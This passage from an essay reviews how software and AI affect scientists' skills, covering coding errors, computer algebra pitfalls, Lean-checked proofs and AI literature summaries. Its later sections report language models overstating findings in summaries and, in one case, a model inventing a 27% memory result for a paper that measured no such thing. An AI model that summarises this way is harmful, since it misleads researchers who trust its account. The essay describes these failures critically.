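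Larger collections of retractions do not settle the question. *Best Practices in Statistical Computing* reports an analysis of 423 retraction notices in which 18.9% of retractions resulted from analytic errors related to code and data. In *The Epidemiology of Errors in Data Capture, Management, and Analysis*, Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues reviewed 884 notices from clinical and related research, excluding gross misconduct. They found problems with preparing or analysing data in 28%, a category that includes poor choices of statistical method as well as faulty code. The retracted papers' own authors had started the retraction process in 40% of cases, and 31% of the notices did not identify who had. The median notice was 109 words long, which leaves little room to explain how an error was discovered.

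The pattern is also biased, because errors that a scientist finds and corrects before publication lead to no retraction, and errors in code that nobody reads are unlikely to be noticed. Researchers who check code systematically find many errors. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) reports that a mass replication project led by Abel Brodeur found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies it checked, all published after 2022 in leading economics and political science journals.

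Ferman and Finamor's experiment tested whether a surprising result makes people look for mistakes. It used a coding test that the World Bank gave to applicants for research positions, and 1,036 people took part. The applicants read about six real trials in which a type of teaching programme had raised test scores, then analysed data from an invented trial of a similar programme. The data file recorded missing scores as 99, as its documentation explained. Anyone who overlooked this treated the 99s as real scores and got a wrong answer.

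Applicants were randomly assigned which wrong result they would see first. For some, the mistake made the programme look beneficial by about 0.15 standard deviations, close to what most of them expected. For the others, it made the programme look harmful by about 0.16 standard deviations. The correct answer was roughly zero in both versions. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when it led to the unexpected result.

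The applicants wrote this code themselves, in a test with a job at stake, so the figure may not apply to inherited scripts. But it suggests that the share of errors caught, *c* in the formula for the undetected-error rate, is lower for errors whose results agree with what a scientist already believes. Uncaught errors would then push published results towards the accepted view. The effect is also modest, and a surprising result does not guarantee that anybody will look for a bug. Chang's group, for example, found another explanation for its surprisingly poor fit.

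### Scientists who were never taught to program

Many scientists may miss such faults because they had little training in programming, rather than because of deskilling. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) reports estimates that about half of the scientists who program have no formal training in it. A later paper, *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker et al., 2025), cites several surveys in which most scientists reported little education in programming. It also reports that researchers use software testing and code review very inconsistently.

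Formal training is an imperfect measure of skill, because many scientists teach themselves. O'Brien and her colleagues mention studies of experienced computational scientists who treated code with considerable scepticism but did nothing a software engineer would call testing. Locher and Luo also caught errors without first reading the faulty code. A programming course might have helped the people who wrote the NMR scripts, but it would not have taught anyone what a membrane protein should look like.

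None of the three cases is clear evidence of deskilling. A trained programmer could swap two columns by mistake, and Chang's group then gave too little weight to warnings its members presumably knew how to interpret. The NMR scripts relied on a false assumption about operating systems, which looks more like a gap in training than a loss of skill. The Berkeley error concerned statistical mechanics, on which Chandler was a leading authority, and nothing suggests that he or Limmer had lost any skill in it.

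Inherited scripts could still stop people from acquiring a skill. A chemist who averages conformers in a spreadsheet sees each energy next to its shift and may notice when the two are wrongly paired, whereas a student who only runs a script never sees the pairs. The script would prevent the student from acquiring this skill only if the student would otherwise have done the averaging by hand, and no study has compared the two ways of learning.

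Training in one programming language may not be enough for researchers who inherit code. O'Brien interviewed 14 researchers and found that, because software varies within and between laboratories, they worked in several programming languages and libraries and knew some of them only superficially. A biologist who learned to program in R and inherits a MATLAB script may be a beginner in MATLAB.

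## Computer algebra, machine-checked proof and derivation by hand

Scientists who doubt a program's output can compare it with an answer they worked out another way. In theoretical work, that answer usually came from a derivation by hand, but since the 1960s scientists have used software for much of the algebra too.

### The work that software took over

A computer algebra system can keep quantities as letters, whereas an ordinary numerical program needs a value for each one. If a user asks for the area under the curve *x*² between 0 and *a*, the system returns *a*³/3, which is right for any *a*.

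Physicists and mathematicians used to spend years learning to integrate functions and expand them in series by hand. To integrate a function, they looked for a substitution that turned it into one they could find in a printed table. To expand a function in a series, they wrote it as a sum of powers, such as sin *x* = *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120 − …, and kept track of every term needed for the accuracy they wanted.

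Some tasks grow too quickly to do by hand at the sizes scientists now want. One is calculating a determinant, a number obtained from a square grid of numbers. It shows, among other things, whether a set of linear equations has exactly one solution. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. The full formula for a 14-by-14 grid has 14! terms, or about 87 billion. Shortcuts avoid most of these terms but still leave a lot of arithmetic.

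Particle physicists face similar growth. They draw Feynman diagrams to list the ways particles can interact, and each diagram stands for an algebraic expression. Evaluating the expression often means multiplying a string of matrices and taking the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace expands into 3 terms with four matrices and 10,395 with twelve. Martinus Veltman wrote Schoonschip, one of the first computer algebra systems, in the 1960s for this kind of work.

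Any deskilling would be in the shorter calculations that a trained person could once do in an afternoon, since nobody could ever expand 87 billion terms by hand.

### Formulas with missing conditions

Every calculus student learns that

∫ *x*ⁿ d*x* = *x*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1).

For *n* = 2 this gives *x*³/3, but for *n* = −1 it involves division by zero, and the correct answer is the natural logarithm, ln *x*. Computer algebra systems commonly return the general formula without mentioning the exception, as Corless, Jeffrey and Stoutemyer explain in *Integrals of functions containing parameters* (2020). Designers leave exceptions out because they multiply as a calculation goes on, and a full list soon becomes unmanageable. For one integral in the paper, which has three parameters, the standard answer fails in five separate cases.

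A user who substitutes *n* = −1 into the formula gets an error message, but a value close to −1 may give a wrong answer without any warning. For example, a program might calculate *n* as −0.9999999999999999 and then find the area under *x*ⁿ between 1 and 2, which the formula gives as (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(*n* + 1). The true area is about 0.693, but in the usual 16-digit arithmetic 2ⁿ⁺¹ rounds to exactly 1, so the program returns 0.

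Corless and colleagues also describe a case from physics. A weight on a frictionless spring has a natural frequency *k*, and something pushes it at frequency *ω*. Mathematica and Maple both give the motion due to the push as

cos *ωt* / (*k*² − *ω*²),

with no conditions attached. For any *ω* other than *k*, this describes a swing of constant size. At *ω* = *k* the formula breaks down, and the true motion, *t* sin(*kt*)/2*k*, grows without limit. This is resonance, the case an engineer most needs to know about. To obtain the right answer the user has to set *ω* = *k* and run the calculation again, which only someone who already suspects resonance would do.

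Choosing a different constant of integration fixes the problem. An integral is correct only up to a constant, so (*x*ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(*n* + 1) is as good an answer as the usual one. When *n* + 1 is a small number *ε*, *x*^*ε* is close to 1 + *ε* ln *x*, so this expression approaches ln *x* as *n* approaches −1. According to Corless and colleagues, the idea came from the computer scientist William Kahan and may have been circulating informally as early as 1959.

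A second easy mistake is to simplify √(*x*²) to *x*. This works for *x* = 3, but for *x* = −3 the square is 9 and its root is 3, not −3. The area under √(*x*²) between −1 and 1 consists of two triangles and equals 1. Anyone who first simplifies the function to *x* gets 0, which looks plausible.

The leading computer algebra systems usually avoid this error by default. In tests in *Simplifying products of fractional powers of powers* (2012), Mathematica, Maple and Maxima did not automatically reduce *w*/√(*w*²) to 1, and Maple's simplification command turned it into a function that is 1 or −1 depending on *w*. But users who want a tidier formula can request further simplification. Mathematica's PowerExpand command turns √(*x*²) into *x* by assuming that *x* is positive, so a user who forgets that assumption introduces the error themselves.

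Trying a single negative number would expose the error. Few scientists have forgotten that the square root of 9 is 3, and Bahrick and Hall's study suggests that people who studied mathematics in college keep such knowledge for decades. More likely, they miss the error because the step sits in the middle of a two-page formula that nobody reads.

### Three mathematicians and a wrong determinant

Knowing the mathematics helps less when the system makes a mistake that no rule of algebra would predict. Durán, Pérez and Varona (2013), in *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems*, describe how such a mistake nearly misled them. In 1961 Samuel Karlin and Gábor Szegő had proved that determinants of a certain kind are always positive. The three mathematicians suspected the same of a larger family. Before attempting a proof, they had software search for a negative determinant,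 which would refute the conjecture. They used only whole numbers, so rounding could not affect the results.

One of the three mathematicians, working in Mathematica, found counterexamples. Another checked them in Maple and found that they were not counterexamples. The three rechecked their algorithms from scratch and concluded that one of the two systems had to be wrong. Mathematica then also produced counterexamples to the theorem that Karlin and Szegő had proved, and gave different outputs for the same input.

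To convince other people, they needed a simpler example. They filled a 14-by-14 grid with random whole numbers between −99 and 99, multiplied each column by a large power of ten, and added a second grid of small random numbers. They then asked for the determinant twice.

| Calculation | Determinant |
|---|---|
| Mathematica, first time | −3.263 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ |
| Mathematica, second time | −8.158 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ |
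| Maple and Sage | 1.951 × 10⁹⁷⁶² |

Mathematica's answers had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large. A rough estimate by hand would have raised suspicion here. The powers of ten multiply the determinant by 10⁹⁷³³, and a random grid of this size typically has a determinant of about 10³⁰, so the answer should be near 10⁹⁷⁶³. The determinants in the original research lacked this convenient structure.

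The fault had been in Mathematica since version 8, released in November 2010. Durán and colleagues reported it in October 2013, and Wolfram Research, which makes Mathematica, replied that there did appear to be a "serious mistake". The mathematicians complain that users cannot inspect the code of commercial systems and that the makers do not publish lists of known bugs.

If all three had used Mathematica, they might have abandoned a conjecture that had not been disproved. They avoided this because a colleague habitually used a different program and because the results contradicted a proved theorem. They did not need to calculate a large determinant by hand, but they did have to trust the theorem over the software.

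*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) points out that agreement between two systems is better evidence if different people built them on different principles. Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) made such comparisons systematic in *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains this expert-compiled library of almost 10,000 formulas. The researchers translated formulas from it into Maple and Mathematica and had the systems check them. An earlier version of the test had found a sign error in the library.

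A mismatch may also come from the translation, which Greiner-Petter and colleagues regard as the most critical part. For example, mathematicians write *ζ*′(*s*, *a*) for the rate of change of a function of two variables, without showing which variable is changing. Readers in the field know by convention that it is *s*, but somebody has to specify it in the software input.

### Whether people became worse at algebra

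Teachers worried early on that students who let software do the algebra would never learn it, as they had worried about pocket calculators and arithmetic. Heid (1988), in *Resequencing Skills and Concepts in Applied Calculus*, tested this concern with 39 college students in two classes. For the first 12 weeks of a 15-week course, they studied concepts while computer programs drew the graphs and did the routine manipulation. They practised manual skills only in the last three weeks. These students understood the concepts better than a conventional class of 100 and did almost as well in a final exam on routine skills, although the conventional class had practised those skills for all 15 weeks.

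This result is encouraging, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. It suggests that much of the usual drill was unnecessary once students knew what a derivative was for. Heid's students still practised by hand, though later and for less time, so it does not show that they could have skipped the drill altogether. Nor can an exam at the end of term show how long a skill lasts after three weeks of practice. If Bahrick was right that people retain algebra through years of use, the skill may not last long.

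Teachers can also use the software to train students to check its answers. In *Students' Comparison of Their Trigonometric Answers* (2013), students solved equations themselves and compared their answers with those of a computer algebra system. The two often look different even when both are right. According to the paper, such exercises probably develop critical thinking about the software, but further work is needed. Greiner-Petter and colleagues mention a similar proposal to teach students the systems' known traps.

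None of this evidence measures whether professional physicists and mathematicians have become worse at algebra by hand. A decline is a reasonable guess, but its size is unknown. If the studies of skill decay are a guide, physicists who once did long derivations by hand would be rusty but recover quickly, while younger ones who never did them would have more to learn.

### What a proof checker certifies

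A computer algebra system returns an answer without the reasoning behind it. With a proof assistant, the user or an AI system supplies the reasoning and the software checks it. The proof assistant most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem Lean addresses as a "trust bottleneck". No mathematician can personally verify every result their work depends on, so they take many on trust.

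In Lean, both the theorem and its proof are computer code. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how confident they sounded. De Moura notes in *Lean* (2026) that people can also export a proof and check it with separate software.

Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, includes the rule that √(*x*²) = *x* only when *x* is not negative, so anyone using the rule in a proof must first prove that condition. A forgotten assumption therefore stops the proof, whereas a computer algebra system may return an answer that depends on it.

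Writing machine-checkable proofs was so laborious that few mathematicians attempted it until AI systems made it practical in 2026. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using these systems to verify his own papers and gives instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model. AI systems now also find the proofs. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error, and none of those three included Lean code.

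Once Lean has accepted a proof, a human checker has very little to do on the proof itself but still has to work out what the theorem says. Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false theorem through, though independent checkers reduce that risk.

### Reading the statement

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives two lines of Lean that appear to state the theorem, but the statement is false because it covers all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

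Lean accepts these lines because a statement can be well formed and still be false. It would reject any attempted proof of the statement but accept a proof that it is false, which a careless reader could mistake for a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem. Any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the error here, but few theorems can be stated in two lines, and errors in longer statements are harder to spot.

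The Lean code released with a paper sometimes proves less than the paper claims. Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI never said it had, and described the code only as accompanying the papers, but readers who see "checked in Lean" may assume that the main result was checked. The question of what Lean had checked arose again in December 2026, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the ordinary sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*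 (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, which would be enough to refute the conjecture, while the papers also claim that there are infinitely many.

Other statements are too long to read casually. Xena describes a version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that takes more than 10,000 lines of code just to state, because Mathlib lacks some of the definitions. The company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of algebraic objects. An AI system wrote the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions that the theorem's statement depends on, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

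According to the post, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If a mistake had left a group off the list, the theorem would have been false and no proof could exist. This reasoning works well for mistakes that make a statement false, but is weaker for those that make it easier to prove, such as a definition so broad that it lets in groups that do not belong on the list.

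Even running the check can be hard. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to say anything about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. He has no reason to think OpenAI's proofs would fail such tests, but he points out that nobody has yet done all of them.

Reading a formal statement takes some knowledge of Lean and a good deal of knowledge of the field, because the reader has to know what a definition ought to exclude and notice when it doesn't. Mathematicians have learned to do this largely by working with the definitions, trying examples and seeing proofs fail. Taylor is in the best position to do it because the theorems are his own and he knows what he meant. Someone who asks an AI system to prove a conjecture in an unfamiliar area, and then to translate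 it into Lean, has much less to compare the code with.

Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, sees no reason why AI models should not learn to check definitions and statements effectively, so people may not keep this job. The evidence of the past year suggests that he may well be right. But Litt also points to recent formal versions that differ from the English text in ways a reader might not notice. He worries that mathematicians will be able to trust the statements in earlier work without being able to trust the ideas. Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formal proof (2026) are more cautious about the whole enterprise. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, they support large-scale formalisation but fear that doing it hastily would cause lasting damage.

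### Understanding as the aim

Some mathematicians see understanding, rather than certainty about statements, as the aim of their subject. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) in the same week that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Terence Tao, one of the 25, also posted it on his blog. *A Severe Misalignment* calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and warns that mass-producing true-or-false answers could harm the subject. More than 7,200 people had signed it within five days.

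Part of the statement concerns the loss of skills. Supervisors often choose a student's problem for what the student will learn from it, and years of training teach people to ask new questions as well as to answer old ones. The medallists worry that AI systems can now supply the answers without the training. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, makes the same point about exercises in the Korean news report *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026). He says students need to get stuck on exercises and find their own way out, but a language model gives them one solution where several exist.

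Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He took the differences between neighbouring cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and found that the second set rose in steps of 6. He got no further with Fermat, but when a teacher later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. This is one person's memory from half a century ago, though it fits the experiments on desirable difficulties.

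Gowers chose not to sign the letter because he thinks it treats one kind of mathematician as the right kind. Some mathematicians solve problems to understand, while others seek understanding to solve problems, and he believes mathematics has benefited from having both.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that using machine-made proofs is nothing new, because mathematicians already use theorems they have never fully digested. He compares this to finding longitude at sea, which once took great expertise that nobody misses now that satellites do the job. The comparison is fair for proofs that Lean has checked, but it works less well for the statements of theorems. A navigator with a faulty receiver will eventually see the wrong coastline, but mathematicians who are slightly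 wrong about what a theorem states may never find out.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that the aim is understanding but blames mathematicians for rewarding something else. Universities count papers when they hire, he argues, so they have little reason to object to machines that are good at producing them. Litt describes how, under those incentives, a mathematician could have an AI system choose conjectures, prove them and check the proofs, and could publish several short papers a day without becoming more expert. In *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he argues that departments should instead reward people for understanding mathematics and passing it on, whoever or whatever proved it first.

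Litt's evidence that mathematicians are already withdrawing from the subject comes from MathOverflow, a website where they answer one another's research questions. The numbers of questions and answers have both fallen since the beginning of 2025. He attributes this largely to AI, though the site had been losing users to other forums for years. Post counts also don't measure whether the people who stopped posting can still answer the questions.

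## Literature search, AI summaries and the reading of prior work

Durán and his colleagues distrusted Mathematica's determinants because they knew a theorem that the results contradicted. Kaspar Locher found the MsbA structure surprising because he knew what related proteins looked like. Scientists learn most such facts from other people's papers, so how they search and read affects which errors they can catch.

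### What reading gives practice in

Suppose a hydrologist looking up river temperatures in a journal notices, a few pages on, a study showing that a common brand of sensor reads too warm in direct sunlight. Before believing it, she checks the methods, including how many sensors the researchers tested and whether they shaded the reference thermometer. Two years later, a student shows her oddly warm readings from that brand, and she remembers the study. She found work she did not know to look for, judged it by its methods, and remembered enough of it to doubt the student's readings.

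A search engine lists the papers that best match a scientist's query. A study reporting a problem with her sensor, for example, appears only if she already suspects the sensor. She therefore gets less practice at noticing unexpected work, though she still has to choose among the results and read them. An AI summary can take over the choosing and reading too. It gives her the main finding in a few sentences, so she may never look at the methods and has less of the study to remember.

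AI tools can also find papers that a scientist would have missed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes a chapter on the model's "deep literature search". But according to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of findings about such tools, the research assistant Elicit missed more of the relevant studies than the searches behind completed evidence reviews did, although a larger share of what it returned was relevant. Its results also varied when people repeated a search. A scientist who no longer knows how to search any other way is unlikely to find out what the tool missed.

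### Online journals and narrower citation

Worries about narrower reading predate language models. The sociologist James Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, combined a database of 34 million articles and their citations from 1945 to 2005 with records of which journal issues were online between 1998 and 2005. As more issues came online, scientists cited newer articles, cited fewer journals and articles, and concentrated more of their citations on a small number of them.

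Evans attributed this to people searching online journals and following hyperlinks instead of browsing, which is efficient and quickly leads them to the prevailing opinion. A field may then agree faster, but based on fewer findings and ideas.

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, reported the opposite, that citations had become less concentrated. They counted the citations that more than 27 million papers received within two and five years of publication. In 1990, 24% of medical papers accounted for 80% of the citations in medicine. By 2005, it took 33%. The share rose from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. Only the humanities showed no trend.

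They also used Evans's own measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market:

*H* = Σ *s*ᵢ²,

where *s*ᵢ is the share of all citations that paper *i* receives. If ten papers receive 10% each, *H* is 0.10. If one receives 55% and the other nine receive 5% each, *H* is about 0.33. Apart from the two World Wars and a brief period in the late 1980s, this index fell too.

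Uncited papers explain part of the disagreement. A count of citations received can include uncited papers, which never appear in reference lists. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, conclude that citations have become less concentrated mainly because fewer papers go uncited, which they attribute to the growing importance of Asia and Europe. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Larivière and colleagues found that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which ignores uncited papers, fell even when they calculated it from reference lists.

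The more important difference is that Evans studied how citation changed as more issues came online, while Larivière and colleagues studied how it changed over time, whatever the cause. Suppose 1,000 papers share all citations equally, so that *H* is 0.001. If the literature doubles, *H* falls to 0.0005. If online searching then makes citation 20% more concentrated, *H* rises only to 0.0006. The index has fallen by 40% overall, even though searching has narrowed what people cite.

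Larivière and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect of online access, but conclude that what Evans saw was either marginal or an artefact. That goes too far, because growth in the literature could also have hidden a real effect. Their objection about timing is stronger. Scientists take time to find, read and cite a paper and then publish their own, and Evans did not allow a clearly defined delay between papers going online and being cited.

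### AI methods and the range of topics

Evans later worked on a much larger study of AI in research, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It covered 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. The team trained a language model to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether the research had used AI. Experts labelled 1,320 of the papers and agreed closely with one another. Measured against their labels, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. It classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

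Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The AI papers as a group, however, covered a narrower range of topics. To measure the range, the researchers had software place each paper at a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with papers on similar subjects close together. For a random sample of 1,000 papers, they calculated

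*KE* = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖,

the distance from the centre of the sample, **c**, to the paper farthest from it. This "knowledge extent" was typically 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. It depends on a single outlying paper, but a second measure, of how evenly the papers were spread, also showed AI papers to be more concentrated. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

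None of this proves that AI caused the differences. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers clustered in data-rich areas, but AI methods need plenty of data, so this could happen even if AI changed nobody's choice of topic. The career analysis also counted anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user, which gave productive scientists more chances to be included. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, whoever wrote it, a scientist with five papers would have about a 4% chance of being in the AI group, and one with 50 papers about a 31% chance. The AI group would then be more productive on average even if AI had no effect. The gap in output remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they accept that they cannot fully establish cause.

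The study also provides little evidence about reading, because it mostly covered AI used to analyse data, such as neural networks that classify medical images. A chemist who ran ordinary experiments but read only AI summaries would count as a non-user of AI.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring reading, using records of 246 million visits to preprints (papers posted before peer review) that included which search engine had sent each reader. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, readers who came from Bing opened books 26.3% more often than those who came from Google, and the work they opened was slightly newer and less cited. Authors whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing also began to cite newer and slightly less-cited papers.

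Kusumegi and colleagues see this as a sign of broader reading. Evans, however, had counted a shift towards recent work as narrowing, so the age of citations alone cannot show whether reading has broadened. The move towards books and less-cited papers is better evidence of breadth. But people chose whether to use AI, and the data end in June 2024, before AI tools that write whole literature reviews became common.

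A more recent study found little change in either direction. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics in physics and mathematics stayed almost flat. Computer science papers began growing more alike long before 2022, as the field converged on deep learning. The apparent sharp convergence of biomedical papers after 2022 was largely due to more of them containing the same standard passages about licensing and authors' contributions. When the researchers removed 105 stock terms, most of this convergence disappeared.

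### Summaries that claim more than the paper

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the newer models' summaries of the same abstracts had one.

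| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. However, the summaries drew 40 broad conclusions and the originals drew 20, which is a large gap, and a sample of 100 may have been too small to confirm it. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three other models with experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for doctors. The models' odds of drawing a broad conclusion were nearly five times the experts' odds.

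Some of these errors matter much more than others. In one trial, weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, which could mislead a doctor. But a summary that changed "was associated" to "is associated" also counted as an error. Grawitch points out in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the study compared summaries with the abstract and counted any wording that broadened its claims. The percentages therefore measure how often models broadened a claim, not how often they would have misled a competent reader.

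Models can also make up findings. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had written. Claude told him the paper proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper was a study of poems about environmental change from workshops in Manchester and Bristol, and it had not measured memory. The summary was fluent and the figure precise, and Illingworth says he could not have spotted the error from the summary alone if someone else had written the paper.

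Illingworth adds that newer models seldom give him invented references now, but they still overclaim, for example by reporting a correlation as a cause. He cites a 2026 study of this error in six models' summaries of 100 articles, which found that adding instructions to the prompt can reduce it. Asking for accuracy had a less encouraging result in 2025, which suggests that specific instructions may work better than general ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes a check much like Illingworth's. Its authors gave their own unreleased paper to recent GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models, checked every claim in the resulting abstracts against the text, and catalogued the errors.

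In another test, reported in *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences citing earlier work from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write replacements. The human authors had contrasted their work with the cited paper, or disagreed with it, in 19% of cases, while the models did so in 11 to 17%. Giving one model web search made essentially no difference. The models saw only the title, the section heading and the neighbouring sentences, so they often could not have known that the authors disagreed with the cited work. Even so, someone who learns about a field from such text will read about fewer of its disputes.

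Human authors also overstate findings, often in the abstract, which people read first. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claim tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. For example, Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but their results section reports only an association. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) then repeats the causal claim that AI adoption "reduces" the diversity of topics. Even a perfect AI summary of the abstract would pass on the same overstatement.

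A wrong summary may change what people remember of something they saw themselves. Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno used short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian, and 19 of 20 AI summaries of the clips failed to mention the collision, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). In a separate experiment, 83.6% of people who read an accurate description of what they had watched later got the key detail right, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one, according to the Russian news report *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Хусаинов, 2026). A researcher who skims a paper and then reads a faulty summary could be misled in the same way, though the participants were not scientists remembering papers.

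### Narrower reading, wrong summaries and worse appraisal

Scientists may be reading more narrowly, AI summaries may be wrong, and scientists may have become worse at appraising papers. Any of these claims could be true without the others, but people who worry about AI and the literature often conflate them.

The evidence on narrower reading is mixed, and most of it comes from citations, which are a poor record of what people read. Wilson Quarterly's *virtually invisible* describes a Cornell University study in which free access to articles led many more people to read them but did not increase citations. Authors can also cite work they have not read. In 2026, ACL, a leading language-processing research association, found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent literature. The visits that Kusumegi and colleagues tracked are a closer measure of reading, and they suggest that it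 is becoming broader.

There is much better evidence that summaries contain errors, although the most detailed error rates come from models that have since been replaced. The errors are not limited to overstatement. Labenbacher et al. (2026) found that free AI tools could not reliably detect or flag retracted papers, so a scientist who relied on one could read about the retracted cancer microbiome study without learning of the retraction. On the wider web, Petrova (2026) reports that the sources cited in Google's AI search summaries failed to support one factual claim in nine. These are faults in the tools, and a scientist who opens the original paper can still catch them.

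No study described here has tested whether scientists have become worse at appraising papers, and the nearest evidence comes from studies of other groups. *The summary that ate the caveat* cites experiments by Melumad and Yun, with more than 10,000 participants, in which people who learned from AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who used web search. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, however, undergraduates learned more when they could use AI. The non-existent references in ACL papers look more like neglect than a loss of ability, since looking up a title takes no special skill. Inexperience may also contribute. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) argues that junior authors have more trouble spotting invented references because they know the literature less well.

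Scientists may also judge papers less well without having lost any skill, because a familiar sign of quality has become less reliable. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or conference. Among papers with signs of AI writing, the relationship was reversed. A reviewer who still takes polished, complex prose as a sign of careful work would therefore make more mistakes than before.

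If appraisal skills did decline, AI might make up for some of the loss. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on papers about microbes and cancer, the field of the retracted study. Most of the models' ratings of evidence strength matched the experts' consensus or were one step away. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, however, concludes that general-purpose models are unproven at appraising evidence on their own, and that combining their judgements with a person's helps much less when the task requires complex judgement. The models in the cancer study also tended to name the same limitations as one another, while the experts named different, complementary ones. A laboratory that replaced three human readers with three models might therefore get similar ratings but miss some of the flaws the people would have found.

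## How working scientists use language models, and what the studies can show

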